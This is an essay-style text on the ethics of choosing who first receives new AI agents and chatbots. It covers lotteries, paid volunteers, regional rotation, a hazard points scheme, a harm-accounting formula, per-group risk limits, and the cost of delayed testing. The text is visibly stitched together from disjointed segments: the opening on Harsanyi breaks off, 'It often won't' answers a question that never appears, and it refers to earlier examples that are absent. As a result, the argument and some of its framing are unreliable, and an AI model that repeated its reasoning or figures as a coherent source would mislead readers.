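When the harms are equal, choosing the first region by lottery doesn't change the total harm, but most people would still think it fairer than simply picking one. They would also think it fairer to toss a coin when two people need a single medicine equally badly, though this doesn't change the total benefit. Bradley and Stefansson (2023) argue in *Fairness and risk attitudes* that this common judgement undermines one of the best-known arguments for utilitarianism, by the economist John Harsanyi.

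When the group's members are more easily hurt, leaving them out of the draw is better than an ordinary lottery by all three calculations, as long as the developer finds the same faults without them. It cuts the total to 100 units and reduces the strongest complaint anyone has before the draw from an expected loss of 2 in a million to about 1 in a million. It also ensures that nobody suffers the double harm at this stage, whereas an ordinary lottery would have about a 63% chance of harming at least one member of the group.

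### Six ways to choose, and what each would miss

It often won't. Suppose a shopping agent has a second fault, which each month makes it overdraw the accounts of 1 in 10,000 customers with less than $500 in the bank. About 20% of all users have balances that low, but only 1% of those on the most expensive plan do. If the developer starts with a million people on that plan, it should expect one case in the first month, and there is a 37% chance that it sees none. If it instead chooses a million people by lottery from all its users, it should expect 20 cases, enough to show a pattern. A developer that misses the fault and then releases the agent to everyone else will harm about 2,000 people a month.

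Even if the developer could recognise the fault from a single case, starting with the richer group would cause an average of about 740 harms in the second month (37% of 2,000). The lottery would cause 20 in the first month and almost certainly prevent the rest. Choosing the people best able to recover therefore reduces the harm from faults that everyone meets, but it can greatly increase the harm from faults that those people don't meet. It works best for a short first stage aimed at the common faults.

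Starting with **staff** has a moral advantage over the other rules because the people exposed include some who decide on the release and profit from it. But a junior employee may not feel free to refuse, and staff testing misses many faults that outsiders will encounter.

**Paid volunteers** have at least agreed to take part, and a developer can recruit the mix of people it needs. It could pay 200,000 people with small bank balances to take part and find the overdraft fault as reliably as by lottery. This would be better for learning than for fairness, because these people would also find the payment hardest to turn down. Volunteers may also use an agent differently when they are paid to use it.

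A **lottery** gives the developer the most representative sample, provided that few people decline. If most do, the first group consists of volunteers again. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough to justify the outcome to those who lose, and that the result must also have been able to easily go the other way. A developer that always starts with account numbers ending in 07 gives new customers what looks like a 1 in 100 chance, but accounts with those numbers were certain to be chosen. A fresh random draw for each release would come closer to meeting Spiekermann's condition.

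**Rotation between regions** shares the burden more evenly over time. Suppose there are 100 releases and 100 regions with a million people each. Under rotation, everyone goes first once. If the developer holds a separate lottery each time, about 37% of people never go first and about 8% go first three times or more. But the releases won't be equally dangerous, and a region may get the worst one because its turn has come. Rotation is also a poor way to learn about any single release. If Finland goes first, the developer learns how the system behaves in Finnish, with Finnish banks and Finnish fraudsters, and must start again almost everywhere else.

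Giving the system first to **those who gain most** is easy to justify to them. A blind person who can use an agent to operate inaccessible websites may reasonably accept a risk that would be foolish for someone who only wants to save a few minutes. Such people also use a product heavily, which exposes faults quickly. But the more they need it, the harder it is for them to stop using it when it goes wrong. The developer may also learn little about people who use it casually and check its work less.

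### Sharing hazards by points

Rotation treats every turn as equal. In *Just Garbage*, the philosopher Peter Wenz proposes a points system that accounts for differences between hazards and between the people who bear them. Each unwanted facility would be worth a set number of points, such as 25 for a nuclear plant and 5 for a municipal rubbish dump. Every community would have to earn points by hosting facilities, including those it already had, and wealthier communities would have to earn more.

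Wenz bases his scheme on the principle that people who benefit from an activity should bear its burdens. Wealthier people generally consume more, so more of the toxic waste is produced on their behalf. He also rejects letting communities sell their consent, because health is a vital interest, and societies don't leave vital matters such as schooling or wartime service entirely to the market. He expects the scheme to reduce pollution too, because wealthy people control factories, advertising and the media, and would soon find ways to produce less waste if they had to live beside it.

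Developers who start with their top-paying subscribers already put some of the risk on wealthier people, as Wenz would want, though they do it for commercial reasons. His prediction about incentives is plausible here too, but only for faults that wealthy people encounter. They would get a fault that deletes inboxes fixed quickly, but they might never hear of the overdraft fault.

A points scheme would also be harder to run for AI than for rubbish dumps, because officials know roughly how hazardous a dump is before they build it, but nobody can score a new agent accurately in advance. A developer could award the points afterwards, based on the harm it measured, and let groups with high totals go later in the next release. This would at least create the record across releases that Hansson's rule needs. It would not help people who receive emails from the users, because the scheme would have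 no record of them and they couldn't build up points.

### Whose losses go into the calculation

All these comparisons depend on what a developer counts as harm. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a formula for judging a deployed AI system. In simplified form, it is

net value = U − λ(C + Σ *p*ₖ*L*ₖ).

*U* is the value of the requests the system completes correctly, and *C* is the cost of running it, including retries and human review. For each type of failure *k*, *p*ₖ is the chance that it happens on a given request and *L*ₖ is the damage it does. The factor λ converts costs into the same units as *U*.

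Abbas and colleagues warn that if *L*ₖ records only what a failure costs the company, the calculation leaves out harm to users and third parties. Suppose an agent that organises files provides 25 cents of value per request after running costs, but 1 request in 1,000 destroys work that the user must spend $300 to replace. If the company owes no refund and counts only its own losses, it records a gain of 25 cents per request. Including the user's expected loss of 30 cents turns that gain into a net loss of 5 cents per request.

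Abbas and colleagues leave severe harms out of the sum when nobody can price them defensibly, as with a serious medical error. They instead cap the probability of such harms, however valuable the system is. By default, they treat harm to people who did not accept the risk the same way, which would cover the sister whose private letter an agent forwards. The limits must hold for each affected group, not just on average. Abbas and colleagues accept that richer customers may get a faster or more convenient service, but not a safer one.

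The framework concerns systems in operation, not the order in which people get them, but it could also be applied to the early cohort as an affected group. Suppose the limit for a serious harm is 1 in 100,000 people. The two-stage release in the earlier example harms about 200 people out of 100 million, or 1 in 500,000, which is well within the limit. But the first million people face a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. Making the first group smaller wouldn't help, since each member's risk would stay the same. The developer would have to make the system safer before anyone outside used it, or argue that volunteers may accept a higher limit.

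Whoever sets the limits largely decides the result, and the company has an interest in loose limits. Abbas and colleagues therefore want regulators, independent outsiders or the communities at risk to take part, and the numbers to be published with the reasons for them. They add that "a score is not a license", since a good result shows only that someone has written down the assumptions. Their paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the framework, so it is unclear whether companies would disclose honest figures.

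### Separate tests and published rates

The requirement that limits hold for each group suggests that a developer should not be allowed to offer a system in a language or to an age group until it has passed tests designed for that group. The tests would use native speakers, child safety specialists and simulated conversations to find common faults before the group's members encounter them.

The condition is hard to enforce. A model that has learned some Swahili will answer in it even if the developer doesn't advertise the language, so the developer would have to block those conversations or warn the people having them. Age limits depend on guessing users' ages. A developer might also decide that a language with few speakers isn't worth testing and never release there, which would protect its speakers from the system's faults but deny them access to it. Regulators could make this less likely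 by requiring tests in an agreed set of languages before the developer widens access in any of them, though everyone would then have to wait for the slowest test.

Publishing harm rates by group after release would let users see whether people like them were at greater risk, and let outsiders check whether the same groups were repeatedly exposed first. But rates for small groups are unreliable. If one person in a group of 5,000 is harmed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900. Developers should therefore publish the plausible range and the number of people exposed. They would also need to explain how they looked for harm, because otherwise a group that rarely complains would seem safe. Finding out who belongs to each group can be intrusive, particularly for health or ethnicity, and voluntary surveys may be better than guessing from people's conversations.

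Separate tests take time, and the people waiting may lose more than they gain. Suppose 2 million people speak a language in which a health chatbot is not yet available. Each month, it would prevent a serious harm to 1 in 1,000 of them, for instance by spotting a dangerous combination of medicines, and cause an equally serious harm to 1 in 10,000. A month's delay would spare 200 people and leave 2,000 others to suffer harms the chatbot would have prevented. Two months of testing would therefore result in 3,600 more harms than immediate release. If the testing halved the rate of harm the chatbot caused, it would prevent 100 harms a month after release, so offsetting the delay would take three years.

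If the chatbot prevented harm to only 1 in 20,000 people a month, it would help 100 and hurt 200, and it would be better to delay release until the developer had made it safer. People waiting for an agent that tidies inboxes lose only some convenience, which is a poor reason to risk serious harm to them or their correspondents. The length of the tests should therefore depend on what people lose by waiting, and developers should have to produce evidence of that loss, because they also gain from launching early.

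Even when early release would clearly help more people than it hurt, the benefits and harms would fall on different people. Frick could justify early release to each speaker on the grounds that it improved her prospects, while an ex post contractualist would ask what the developer could say to the 200 who were harmed. If the developer let adults choose early access after a specific warning, it could tell most of the 200 that they had known the risk and chosen to take it. A 13-year-old is less able to make that choice, so there is a stronger case for requiring the developer to finish the tests for her age group first.
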